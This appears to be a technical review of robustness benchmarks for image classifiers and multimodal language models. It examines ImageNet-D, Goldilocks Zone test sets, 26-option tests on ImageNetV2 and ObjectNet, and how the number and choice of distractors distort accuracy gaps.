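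LLaVA's results on ImageNet-D fit this explanation. It scored 52.9% on pictures with varied backgrounds, but only 40.5% on varied textures and 36.3% on varied materials. Each of the last two groups has about 500 pictures, so random guessing would almost never score that far below 50%. In those groups, LLaVA tended to choose CLIP's wrong answer over the right one. The template listed the two names in the same order for all three groups, so a general preference for the second name cannot explain the differences between them.

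LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder of a surrogate that got every one of these pictures wrong, yet it chose the true label 72% of the time, the same as MiniGPT-4. A model can evidently use CLIP's encoder and still answer differently. One possible reason is that LLaVA's language model receives many vectors for different parts of the picture instead of CLIP's single one. The original LLaVA also had weaknesses unrelated to its encoder. Liu and colleagues report that it did badly on questions calling for short answers, for which it had little training data. LLaVA-1.5 added such data and a larger projector. The original LLaVA's drop to chance therefore probably reflects both the CLIP-chosen distractors and trouble with the format, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

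### Do the failures transfer to other models?

Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested whether their set was hard only for the surrogate models used to select it. They built test sets from the shared failures of one to eight surrogates, then measured the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, none of which had been used in the selection. The accuracy of all three fell as the number of surrogates rose, though more slowly beyond four, the number they then used. They concluded that failures shared by several known models carry over to new ones.

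The experiment shows that the difficulty extends beyond a single network. But five of the eight possible surrogates were versions of CLIP, and so was one of the three test models. The other two were LLaVA, which contains a surrogate's encoder, and MiniGPT-4, whose encoder learned from that surrogate's features. Ordinary classifiers provide better evidence of transfer, although they were trained on the same photographs as the ResNet-50 on the panel. ViT-B/16, for example, fell from 72% accuracy on ImageNet to 12% on ImageNet-D. A model unrelated to both CLIP and ImageNet classifiers would have been a stronger test, but none of the 25 models clearly qualifies.

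They also applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs the surrogates missed | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

Zhang, Pan and colleagues cite these figures to show that generated pictures can expose failures about as well as real ones. The figures also show that selection alone can produce a loss of this size, since all three models did worse on the filtered but unaltered photographs than on ImageNet-D. Part of that extra difficulty may come from photographs that show objects of several classes. A filter that selects for errors will pick out many of these, whereas human checkers limited ImageNet-D to pictures of a single class. Still, a gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-D does not isolate the effect of strange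 backgrounds, textures and materials. Measuring that effect would require comparing ImageNet-D with equally filtered photographs, and in that comparison MiniGPT-4 does 6.7 points better on ImageNet-D.

### The Goldilocks Zone test sets

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) presents an automated method for making such tests, with newer models at each step. The "Goldilocks zone" refers to changes larger than slight pixel alterations but smaller than a switch from photographs to sketches.

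For ImageNet, the first round starts with a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". The language model GPT-6 Luna proposes ten edits, each of which adds another object or creature, changes how the dragonfly looks, or changes the setting. A second language model discards captions with a perplexity of 80 or more, meaning their wording is too improbable. The image generator SDXL turns each remaining caption into a picture, and an object detector rejects pictures where it finds no dragonfly. A surrogate then picks the picture with the highest loss, the one where it gives the true label the lowest probability. That picture's caption starts the next round. In one example, three rounds place the dragonfly "against a blurred pond background", then surround it with tiny orbiting planets, then perch it on a porcelain teacup.

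The number of rounds is called the depth. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, mean accuracy over four ImageNet classifiers fell steeply with depth, whichever image generator Sivakumar and colleagues used:

| Image generator | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0 | 49.5 | 24.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3 | 40.5 | 21.3 |

A second set of averages, apparently for the same configuration as the SDXL row, is 74.2%, 48.5% and 31.6%, so the figure for depth 3 is uncertain by several points. Accuracy on unedited generated pictures was either within about one point of accuracy on photographs or higher, so the pictures' artificial look can't be the main cause of the drop. On ImageNet-D's own classes, the tested classifiers averaged 11.8% at depth 3, compared with 19.7% on ImageNet-D.

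The first selection effect also applies to these averages, because ResNet-50 is both the surrogate and one of the four classifiers. But even if ResNet-50 scored zero at depth 3, the other three would average only 32% in the SDXL row, so including it cannot explain most of the loss. Sivakumar and colleagues also repeated the procedure with five other surrogates, and accuracy fell each time. They then looked for edits that were hardest for all six surrogates and tested them on three contrastive classifiers that had not been used for selection. Some failures were shared across these quite different models. The contrastive classifiers were 11.9 points less accurate on pictures with a hot-air balloon than on other versions of the same scene, and 9.4 points less accurate on those with a telephone booth. Three other edits shared by the surrogates, such as adding a chandelier, lowered accuracy by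 only two to three points.

But the balloon also points to a problem with the labels. ImageNet has a "balloon" class, so a classifier that answers "balloon" may be naming something in the picture. Adding another object or creature lowered accuracy more than changing the labelled object's appearance or the setting did, as one would expect if such answers caused part of the drop.

The detector also makes mistakes. Seven people examined 699 pictures generated without the detector step. The detector accepted 79 in which people could not find the labelled object, roughly one in six of those it accepted. Selection by loss may raise that share, because a surrogate will usually have a high loss on a dragonfly picture without a dragonfly. If five candidates pass the detector and each independently has a 16% chance of lacking the object, there is a 58% chance that at least one lacks it, and selection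 by loss may well pick that one. ImageNet-D had people check the pictures after selection. The Goldilocks method deliberately omits human checks, so its accuracy at depth 3 probably makes the classifiers look worse than they are.

For multimodal language models, Sivakumar and colleagues started from two collections of questions about photographs, VQAv2 and GQA, instead of ImageNet labels. They kept questions whose answer was a physical object, which the detector could check for, and dropped questions about colours or counts, which the edits might change. For example, an edited picture might show a cow wearing a crown, and the model would still have to name the animal. Gemma-4-12B selected the hard pictures, and eight models from seven families answered in a word or short phrase. Their accuracy fell at each further depth, with a drop of about 23% overall and 41% in the worst case.

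This part of the test avoids the second effect, because the prompt offers no wrong answer for CLIP to have chosen. It also has no 50% floor to correct for. The first effect remains, because a model's failures still determine which pictures enter the set. Accuracy also fell when a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, selected the pictures, so the drop does not depend on Gemma's particular mistakes. But the eight models tested include members of both the Gemma and Qwen families, so each version's results include relatives of the model that selected its pictures. Li recommends reporting results for such relatives separately.

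## Twenty-six options: ObjectNet and ImageNetV2

ImageNet-D gave CLIP a long list of names to choose from and LLaVA only two. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting MLLMs*, avoided this mismatch by giving both kinds of model the same 26 names for each picture. They converted ten datasets this way, including ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and all 313 classes of ObjectNet. They wanted to measure how well multimodal language models classify pictures in general, so they report accuracies without calculating the gaps between them.

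For each picture, the study put the correct label at a random letter from A to Z and filled the other 25 places with randomly chosen wrong names. The multimodal model had to reply with a letter, while a contrastive classifier chose among the same 26 names. The study covers six contrastive classifiers and ten multimodal language models. The language models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 4 to 10 billion parameters.

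Liu and colleagues chose this format after trying two others. When they asked for the main object without offering any names, models tended to answer with common words, such as "person" for a picture labelled "bikini". A prompt listing all of ImageNet's class names took more than 10,000 tokens, too many for LLaVA-1.5. Newer models could fit the list but often wrote long replies, occasionally with invented content. A person or another model would have had to grade those replies, while a letter is easy to grade. The researchers used 26 options instead of the usual four to make the questions harder.

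Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem a year earlier in *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, the first evaluation on shifted data of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. They put every class name into the prompt, which worked for their 13 datasets, but they considered this impractical for ImageNet's thousand classes.

### Accuracies and gaps

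The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points for five of the 16 models. A negative gap means the model did better on the shift set than on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 gap | ObjectNet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 96.3 | 95.5 | 81.8 | 0.8 | 14.5 |
| SigLIP | 97.7 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 58.1 | −2.1 | 18.2 |
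| LLaVA-OneVision | 94.0 | 95.1 | 88.0 | −1.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 97.4 | 96.8 | 86.9 | 0.6 | 10.5 |

The 2019 classifiers lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. Among the 16 models tested here, the largest loss is 1.2 points, and all three LLaVA models improve. Losses on ObjectNet are still large, ranging from 6.0 points for LLaVA-OneVision to 22.4 for InternVL-2.

With 26 options, lucky guesses have little effect on these results. Correcting for chance raises LLaVA-1.5's ObjectNet gap from 18.2 to 18.9 points and changes the other gaps in the table by less.

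LLaVA-OneVision's small ObjectNet gap partly reflects robustness, since no other model in the study scored higher on ObjectNet. But a model can also shrink its gap by scoring lower on the reference set, ImageNet. LLaVA-OneVision's gap is 6.0 points smaller than that of SigLIP, which supplies its image encoder. Of those points, 2.3 come from a higher ObjectNet score and 3.7 from a lower ImageNet score.

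The ImageNet scores depend on more than the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, yet it scored 20 points below CLIP ViT-L. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder and the training data but replaced Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's language model, with the newer Qwen2. The average over ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a fourth general dataset rose from 75.3% to 86.0%. Replacing the encoder with SigLIP's and keeping Vicuna raised the average only to 78.8%.

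Raising the image resolution for the SigLIP and Vicuna combination lowered its average from 78.8% to 58.3%, because the extra image tokens and the text exceeded Vicuna's input limit and part of the input was cut off. The same change slightly helped the version with Qwen2, which has a longer limit.

### Different names for the same classes

Oddly, both LLaVA models in the table score higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, by more than four standard errors. These gaps are too large to be an accident of which pictures the sets contain. The wording of the options is a more likely cause.

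ImageNet and ImageNetV2 have the same 1,000 classes, but Liu and colleagues used different names for some of them. Their appendix of food-related classes lists "coho", "ice lolly", "french loaf" and "hog" for ImageNet, and "silver salmon", "popsicle", "baguette" and "pig" for ImageNetV2. The ImageNetV2 list also has clarifications such as "ram (adult male sheep)", much like the edits that CLIP's developers made to ImageNet's names. According to *CLOOB* (2021), one of those edits changed "kite" to "kite (bird of prey)".

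Clearer class names can raise accuracy on the same images. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) compared three sets of ImageNet class names for CLIP and got the best results with the set edited to keep the classes distinct.

The effect could be stronger for a language model that doesn't know the words well. Liu and colleagues tested Vicuna's vocabulary by giving it written descriptions of ImageNet objects, with 26 names to choose from and no picture. It identified 70.7% of the objects overall, but only 16% of those labelled "sorrel" and 6% of those labelled "cairn". In ImageNet, a sorrel is a reddish horse and a cairn is a terrier, though the words also mean a herb and a heap of stones. LLaVA-1.5, which was given the pictures, identified only 20% and 8% of the objects in these classes. GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues used to sort the classes, made the same kind of mistake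 and put "sorrel" under food. The food list for ImageNetV2 has no sorrel, which would make sense if the horse had a clearer name there.

This explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, which both use Vicuna and have the two largest reversed gaps (2.1 and 2.8 points). It fits LLaVA-OneVision less well, because that model uses Qwen2, and two other models built on Qwen2 did slightly worse on ImageNetV2, as expected. Running both sets with the same list of names would show how much of the reversal comes from wording.

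### The same classifiers with the full list

Contrastive classifiers can also choose among all the names, because comparing a picture with a thousand vectors takes little computation. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports such results for CLIP and the original SigLIP. InternVL's documentation gives them for InternVL-C, a contrastive classifier that Liu and colleagues did not test. In the table below, the rows with 26 names repeat Liu and colleagues' figures. The versions of CLIP and SigLIP may differ slightly between the two papers, for example in picture resolution.

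| Model | Names offered | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 gap | ObjectNet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | all | 75.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 26 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 81.8 | 0.8 | 14.5 |
| SigLIP | all | 83.2 | 77.1 | 82.9 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| SigLIP | 26 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| InternVL-C | all | 83.2 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

The three classifiers score about six points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet when they choose from all the class names, but the gap nearly disappears when they choose from 26. Shortening the list removed about 85% of CLIP's errors on both datasets, so the difference between its two scores also shrank.

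On ObjectNet the gap moved the other way, probably in large part because the test set changed. Robustness studies commonly use only the part of ObjectNet that shares classes with ImageNet. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025), for instance, evaluates only on those 113 classes. Tschannen and colleagues don't state which version they used, but judging by the numbers, it was probably the smaller one. If both tests had used the same pictures and the same full list of names, cutting the list to 26 would have removed only a sixth of SigLIP's ObjectNet errors. That seems too few, because an error remains after such a cut only if the model ranks many wrong names above the right one, and in about two thirds of InternVL-C's ObjectNet errors, the right name was still among its first five choices.

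If so, the two ObjectNet gaps in the table measure different things. Liu and colleagues compare ImageNet with all of ObjectNet, where most pictures belong to classes that ImageNet lacks. The gap of 14.5 points may reflect odd camera angles, but it may also reflect classes that are harder to recognise from any angle.

### How random options forgive near misses

Why does a short list remove so many errors? Suppose a model would place the true label $r$-th if it ranked all $K$ names in the dataset. On the full list it is right only if $r = 1$. On the shorter test it competes with $m$ distractors drawn at random from the $K-1$ wrong names. There are $r-1$ names that the model prefers to the true one, and it answers correctly as long as the draw misses all of them. Of the $\binom{K-1}{m}$ possible draws, $\binom{K-r}{m}$ do so, which gives

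$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{\binom{K-r}{m}}{\binom{K-1}{m}}$$

When the correct label ranks second, this simplifies to $1 - m/(K-1)$, the chance that the distractors drawn don't include the top-ranked label. With 25 distractors from ImageNet, that chance is 97.5%.

*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) counts draws in the same way to work out a classifier's average accuracy on smaller sets of classes. The next table applies the formula to lists of three lengths. Its values are calculated, and Liu and colleagues did not publish or measure them. The 200-name column corresponds to ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

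| Options | Place of the true label | 1,000 names | 313 names | 200 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | second | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| 4 | fifth | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 26 | second | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 26 | fifth | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

InternVL-C's results illustrate how using 26 options can narrow the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The model's first choice was right for 83.2% of ImageNet pictures, and the true label was among its first five choices for 97.3%. On ImageNetV2, the figures are 77.3% and 94.7%. In the harshest case, every true label ranked second to fifth is in fifth place, and those ranked lower never win. With 26 options, InternVL-C would then get about 96.0% on ImageNet and 93.0% on ImageNetV2, and the gap would fall from 5.9 points to 3.0. In the most generous case, the true labels ranked second to fifth are all in second place and those ranked lower are all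 in sixth, and the gap would be only 0.4 points. The published gaps of 0.8 points for CLIP and 0.2 for SigLIP are what one would expect from this narrowing.

The formula suits contrastive classifiers because they score each name separately, so removing one name leaves the order of the others unchanged. Zheng and colleagues' result depends on this property. A multimodal language model processes all the options together, so the presence of "windmill" next to "lighthouse" may change how it interprets the image. It may also be biased toward certain option letters. The formula is therefore an approximation for LLaVA or Qwen2-VL.

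### Why list length affects the gap

When a model ranks the true label fifth, cutting the list to 26 options corrects the error 90% of the time on ImageNet but only 71% of the time on ObjectNet. A model that gets 80% right on both sets with the full lists, and ranks the true label fifth whenever it is wrong, would score 98.1% on ImageNet and 94.3% on ObjectNet with 26 options. The gap would grow from zero to 3.8 points without any change to the pictures or the model. On a shift set with 200 names, it would be 6.4 points. Giving the reference set and the shift set the same number of options therefore doesn't treat them equally, at least in its effect on errors from the original task.

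However, fifth place among ObjectNet's 313 names is usually a worse miss than fifth place among ImageNet's 1,000. Deleting 687 of ImageNet's wrong names at random would move a fifth-place label up to somewhere between second and third on average, because most of the wrong names ranked above it would be gone. If ObjectNet's names were a random sample of ImageNet's, drawing 25 of them would be no different from drawing 25 from the whole list, and a 26-option test would be equally hard on both. Such a test is arguably fairer than comparing a choice among 313 names with a choice among 1,000.

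But the difficulty of random distractors depends on how many similar classes the list contains, and neither list is a random sample. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, so a photograph of a dog will on average have about three other breeds among its 25 distractors, while a photograph of a lighthouse will rarely have another tower. ObjectNet consists of things that people could photograph at home, so its random distractors are mostly other household objects.

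Researchers who test recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, know this problem well. To save computation, many of them check whether a system ranks the item a user chose above a random sample of other items, although the real system has to rank the whole catalogue. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, calculate that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 still has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when it competes with only 100 random items.

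*On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, by Krichene and Rendle, shows that sampling can also reverse the order of two systems. In an experiment with real recommenders and film ratings, several common measures would have ranked the worst recommender first, no matter how many times the researchers repeated the sampling.

The same could happen with pictures. Suppose one model gets 80% of the ImageNet pictures right on the full list and ranks the true label 200th for the rest. Another gets only 70% right but always ranks the true label second when it is wrong. With 26 options, the first would score about 80% and the second 99%. The second model clearly has more information about the pictures it misses, but the first is better at ImageNet's original task, so whether the new ranking is wrong depends on the purpose of the test.

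Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling where possible and otherwise scaling up the sampled rank to estimate the rank in the full list. This simple correction doesn't help with plain accuracy, because a label that comes first among 26 gets an estimated rank of one, so every answer that counted as correct still does.

### From four options to twenty-six

Liu and colleagues directly measured how the number of options affects accuracy, but only for Qwen2-VL on ordinary ImageNet and Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. Accuracies are in percent.

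| Dataset | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 26 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 97.4 |
| Food101 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 96.2 |

They describe the decreases in accuracy as slight, which is true, but the error rate on ImageNet grew fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.6%. Each additional distractor lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points on ImageNet and 0.14 on Food101. Food101 has only 100 wrong names to draw from, so 25 distractors cover a quarter of them, compared with 2.5% on ImageNet.

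With four options, Qwen2-VL is so close to 100% that a moderately harder set could barely produce a gap. Even with 26 options, its ImageNet accuracy has little room to rise. This experiment didn't include ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so it can't show how a gap changes with the number of options. Liu and colleagues also tried making the questions harder by choosing more confusable distractors.

Four options are still common. Kisel and colleagues call four the standard and use it for all their multiple-choice tests on ImageNet, repeating each test with different random distractors and orders. With shorter lists, a model is less likely to be marked wrong for choosing an object that is in the picture. If a photograph labelled "laptop" also shows a mug, a random draw includes "mug" in only 0.3% of four-option questions, compared with 2.5% of 26-option ones. When the original ImageNet label is the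 right answer, Kisel and colleagues also exclude the names from their own relabelling of the picture from the distractors.

The number of class names a model chooses from can affect different kinds of model differently. Han and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 beat CLIP on the three natural-image datasets with ten classes or fewer. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, it scored 98.2% to CLIP's 96.1%. CLIP was ahead on the four datasets with 62 classes or more, narrowly on satellite pictures but by 58.2% to 37.0% on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles. A robustness comparison based only on the short lists would therefore have favoured LLaVA-1.5. The datasets also differ in content, so list length may not be the only reason for the difference.

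More options don't always lower accuracy, either. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B with repeated rounds of multiple-choice questions rather than a single question per picture. Going from five options to ten raised accuracy on car models from 46.2% to 67.7% but lowered it on dog breeds by 22.4 points. Offering more options at a time may reduce the number of rounds, and so the chances to discard the right name, but make the choice in each round harder.

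For a shift set that shares its classes with ImageNet, a tester can remove the effect of list length by drawing the distractors for both sets from the same names. For ObjectNet, this would mean using only the 113 shared classes, with ImageNet photographs of those classes as the reference set. With 25 distractors drawn from the 112 wrong names, a correct label that the model ranks fifth would come out on top only 36% of the time, so fewer near misses would also be scored as correct. Repeating the test with 4, 26 and all 113 names would show whether the gap between the two sets depends on the number of options.

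## How the wrong options are chosen

Random distractors are mostly too easy, as Qwen2-VL's score of 99.5% with four options suggests. Testers can make the question harder without adding options by picking wrong names that resemble the right one. Kisel and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using GPT-4o and three open multimodal models from 2024 and 2025. They tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs and no shift set.

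### The relabelled photographs

Their relabelling covers 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 50 photographs each. They left out most wild animals, which non-experts struggle to tell apart, but kept the dog breeds. Trained annotators named every ImageNet class they could see in a photograph or recorded that there was none. Annotators could not keep a thousand classes in mind, so the annotation tool showed 20 model predictions beside each photograph. This may have nudged them towards the models' answers, but it also kept them from overlooking objects.

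| What the annotators found | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Only the original label | 51.8% |
| The original label and others | 34.4% |
| One different label | 6.1% |
| Several different labels | 3.5% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 4.3% |

The annotators did not find the labelled object in about 14% of the photographs. In a second round of checking, about half of their new labels in the third row proved completely wrong.

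For the multiple-choice experiment, Kisel and colleagues selected one photograph per class, 625 in all. In each of several runs, they gave the model four options and it replied with a letter.

### Random names, similar names and confused classes

The simplest method draws the three distractors at random from the other 999 names.

The second method uses only the class names, not the images. It turns each name into a vector with BERT, a language model, and picks as wrong options the names whose vectors are close to the correct label's.

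The third method uses the mistakes of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet and the most accurate model in the study on the original labels (90.1%). Entry $C_{ij}$ of EVA-02's confusion matrix is the number of pictures labelled $i$ that it assigned to class $j$. For a picture labelled $c$, the method favours the wrong names $j$ with the largest $C_{cj}$.

The table shows accuracy on the original labels, in percent. The results in the last column come from a prompt that lists all 1,000 class names, a format that has its own difficulties.

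| Model | Random | BERT | EVA-02 | All 999 wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.62 | 95.86 | 90.66 | 74.69 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.34 | 93.13 | 85.80 | 64.16 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.64 | 92.68 | 83.72 | 63.68 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.28 | 88.59 | 79.93 | 42.56 |

GPT-4o made about 25 times as many errors with EVA-02's distractors as with random ones. The four models' scores are within 0.4 points of one another with random distractors but spread over almost 11 points with EVA-02's, in the same order as with the full list.

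Kisel and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.32 points for the four-option scores. These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same photographs. With 625 photographs, the choice of photographs alone gives an accuracy of 90% a standard error of about 1.2 points.

### A smaller fall in an earlier study

Liu and colleagues had also used BERT to choose distractors. When they replaced the 25 random distractors in their 26-option questions with the 25 names closest to the correct one by BERT similarity, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.3 points for Qwen2-VL, 2.2 for CLIP and 1.5 for SigLIP, which they called a slight decrease. Kisel and colleagues dispute this, since the models they tested lost between 3.8 points (GPT-4o) and 10.7 points (LLaVA-OneVision) with BERT distractors. They also point out that Liu and colleagues ran the experiment only once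 and gave no confidence intervals.

The single run is unlikely to be the reason, because Liu and colleagues used all 50,000 validation photographs and the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.1 percentage points.

The number of options explains more, because it changes the baseline. A random draw of 25 wrong names has a 47% chance of including at least one of the label's 25 nearest neighbours, compared with 7% for a draw of three. The 26-option questions with random wrong names were therefore already fairly hard, and Qwen2-VL scored 2.1 points lower on them than on four-option questions with random wrong names. Measured from the four-option questions, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points in total, from 99.5% to 95.1%, while Qwen3-VL's fell by 6.2 points.

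The direction of the remaining difference is unexpected. The questions with 26 options should be harder, because the 25 nearest names include the three nearest, and Qwen3-VL is a newer and much larger model than the Qwen2-VL that Liu and colleagues tested. But the two studies have no model in common for this comparison and did not word the class names identically. The estimate from the smaller sample could also easily be off by a point or two, so 95.1% and 93.1% do not clearly conflict. Whether the effect counts as slight depends more on the model, because the same method lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy nearly three times as much as GPT-4o's.

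### Similar names and similar pictures

BERT works well for some classes. For "computer keyboard" it finds "typewriter keyboard", "keyboard space bar" and "laptop computer". But for "lens cap" the nearest names are "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which Kisel and colleagues consider no harder than random choices. These names share a word with "lens cap", but the objects are easy to tell apart. "Camera" would be a better distractor because a lens cap is usually on a camera, but the two names share no word.

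EVA-02's distractors are probably harder because they come from its mistakes on pictures. But these are the mistakes of one classifier trained on ImageNet's own photographs and labels. Kisel and colleagues report that the multimodal models tend to fail on different classes and pictures, so EVA-02's list may omit the name that GPT-4o would have chosen. The matrix also contains few mistakes. If it counts the 50 validation photographs of each class, EVA-02 makes about five mistakes per class on average, and an easy class may have none to choose from.

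Some of its mistakes have little to do with vision. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", with essentially the same pictures in each. Kisel and colleagues list twelve such pairs and accept either name. Without that allowance, if the correct answer and a distractor come from the same pair, a model can only guess between them.

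A tester can also pick distractors for each picture separately, as in ImageNet-D. *African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) used the three wrong names that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, rated highest for the picture. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) did the same with four wrong names. This keeps most of the difficulty of the full list. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, CLIP scored 75.2% with all the names and 78.3% with five. Most of its errors on the full list were evidently confusions with a few close relatives, which were still among the five options.

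Both groups chose a version of OpenCLIP that none of their multimodal models used as an encoder, so that the test would not be unfairly hard for some of them. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because it does not exclude models that use other versions of OpenCLIP. Idefics-1, one of the twelve models that Geigle and colleagues tested, contains a larger OpenCLIP network and had the lowest average on their main benchmark. It may simply be a weak model, but shared errors are a real possibility. In the same study, three multimodal models, including Idefics-1, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on ImageNet pictures misclassified by the CLIP model that their encoder came from.

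### When a wrong option is in the picture

When a classifier predicts "desk" for a picture labelled "laptop", the picture may also contain a desk. Confusion matrices therefore include pairs of objects that often appear together as well as pairs that look alike, and a distractor taken from one is much more likely than a random name to describe the picture correctly. Kisel and colleagues could remove such distractors because they had relabelled the photographs, but a tester working with a shift set usually has only one label per picture.

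Another version of the test offered the original label and the annotators' labels together, with random names in the remaining places. GPT-4o's accuracy against the original labels fell from 99.6% to 91.8%, although in most of the new "errors" it must have chosen something the annotators had seen in the photograph. For 36 of the photographs, the annotators had replaced the original label with a single different one. GPT-4o chose the new label for these photographs 52% of the time, about as often as the old one.

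Random distractors have the opposite problem. They hide wrong labels, because a wrong label can still be the closest match among the four options. The annotators did not find the labelled object in 88 of the 625 photographs. Yet with random distractors GPT-4o missed only two or three of the 625 questions on average, so it must have chosen the original label for at least 85 of those 88 photographs. EVA-02's distractors hide wrong labels less reliably. GPT-4o made 58 errors with them, and subtracting the errors on the other photographs leaves about 20 for the 88 doubtful ones, which make up 14% of the sample.

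ObjectNet's contributors photographed objects they had been asked for, so wrong labels should be rarer there than in ImageNet. Harder distractors would then lower the ImageNet score partly because of its wrong labels, with little such effect on the ObjectNet score. The gap between the two scores would shrink for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Researchers who let a language model write the wrong options face the same trade-off between difficulty and correctness. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoConverter, which uses several copies of GPT-4o with different jobs. Some propose wrong options based on particular kinds of error, such as misreading the picture, and another selects the hardest. A checker then gives a confidence rating from 1 to 5 that only one option is right. If the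 rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the wrong options, for up to three rounds.

On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about pictures, four models averaged 41.8% accuracy with the original human-written options, 46.0% with options from a simple prompt and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. Removing the refiner lowered the average further, to 37.8%, but it also lowered the correctness rating from 4.69 to 4.28, which suggests that some of the extra difficulty came from distractors that were also right. Even the checker's top rating of 5 doesn't guarantee that a question is correct. People judged 95% of the questions rated 5 to be correct, and 84% of those rated 4.

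### Photograph distractors on sketches

The list of hard distractors may not fit the pictures in a shift set. EVA-02's matrix, for instance, describes confusions between photographs. An orange might look like a lemon in a photograph, but in a black-and-white sketch it is a circle with some shading, and "ping-pong ball" may be the more tempting wrong answer. A list made from photographs is unlikely to include that label.

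Suppose a model gets 80% of the photographs and 60% of the sketches right when it chooses among all the names. Suppose also that the three hard distractors include a name the model prefers to the right one for 80% of its errors on photographs, but for only 40% of its errors on sketches. The surviving errors are

$$0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.16 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.16$$

so the model scores 84% on both sets, and a gap of 20 points disappears. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed list of hard distractors does not make two sets equally hard.

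Choosing distractors for each image avoids a fixed list but brings in the dataset's own class names. Geigle and colleagues applied their method to three distribution-shift datasets, one of the few direct tests of hard distractors on such images. The figures here are percent accuracies for four of their twelve models, all from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
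|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-2 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 93.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 71.2 | 71.0 | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 | 79.3 | 55.9 |
| Idefics-1 | 60.1 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 50.1 |

All twelve models scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and eight also scored higher on ImageNet-A, whose images were selected to be difficult. LLaVA-1.5 scored 16.9 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, whereas ResNet-152 scored 51.9 points lower.

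The class lists can explain why paintings would be easier than photographs, which can't be explained by LLaVA-1.5 coping better with paintings and toys than ResNet-152, though it may well do so. OpenCLIP picked the distractors from all 1,000 class names for ImageNet but from only 200 for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which leave out classes that are easily confused with one another. The distractors for a terrier are three very similar terriers on ImageNet, whereas even the three closest names on ImageNet-R may be fairly different animals. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000 classes, every model scored 1.3 to 10.0 points lower than on ImageNet.

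Geigle and colleagues think their results suggest that the image encoders represent sketches and other renditions similarly enough to photographs for the language model to recognise them. The sketch column gives that some support. To tell whether the other two columns also support it, we would need a reference score on the same 200 classes.

If the surrogate model, OpenCLIP, can't recognize a drawing, the wrong names it rates highest may still be arbitrary and easy to reject, so the hardest drawings would get the easiest wrong options. It seems safer to collect confusions from several models on both photographs and sketches, merge them into one list per class, and use that list for both sets of images.

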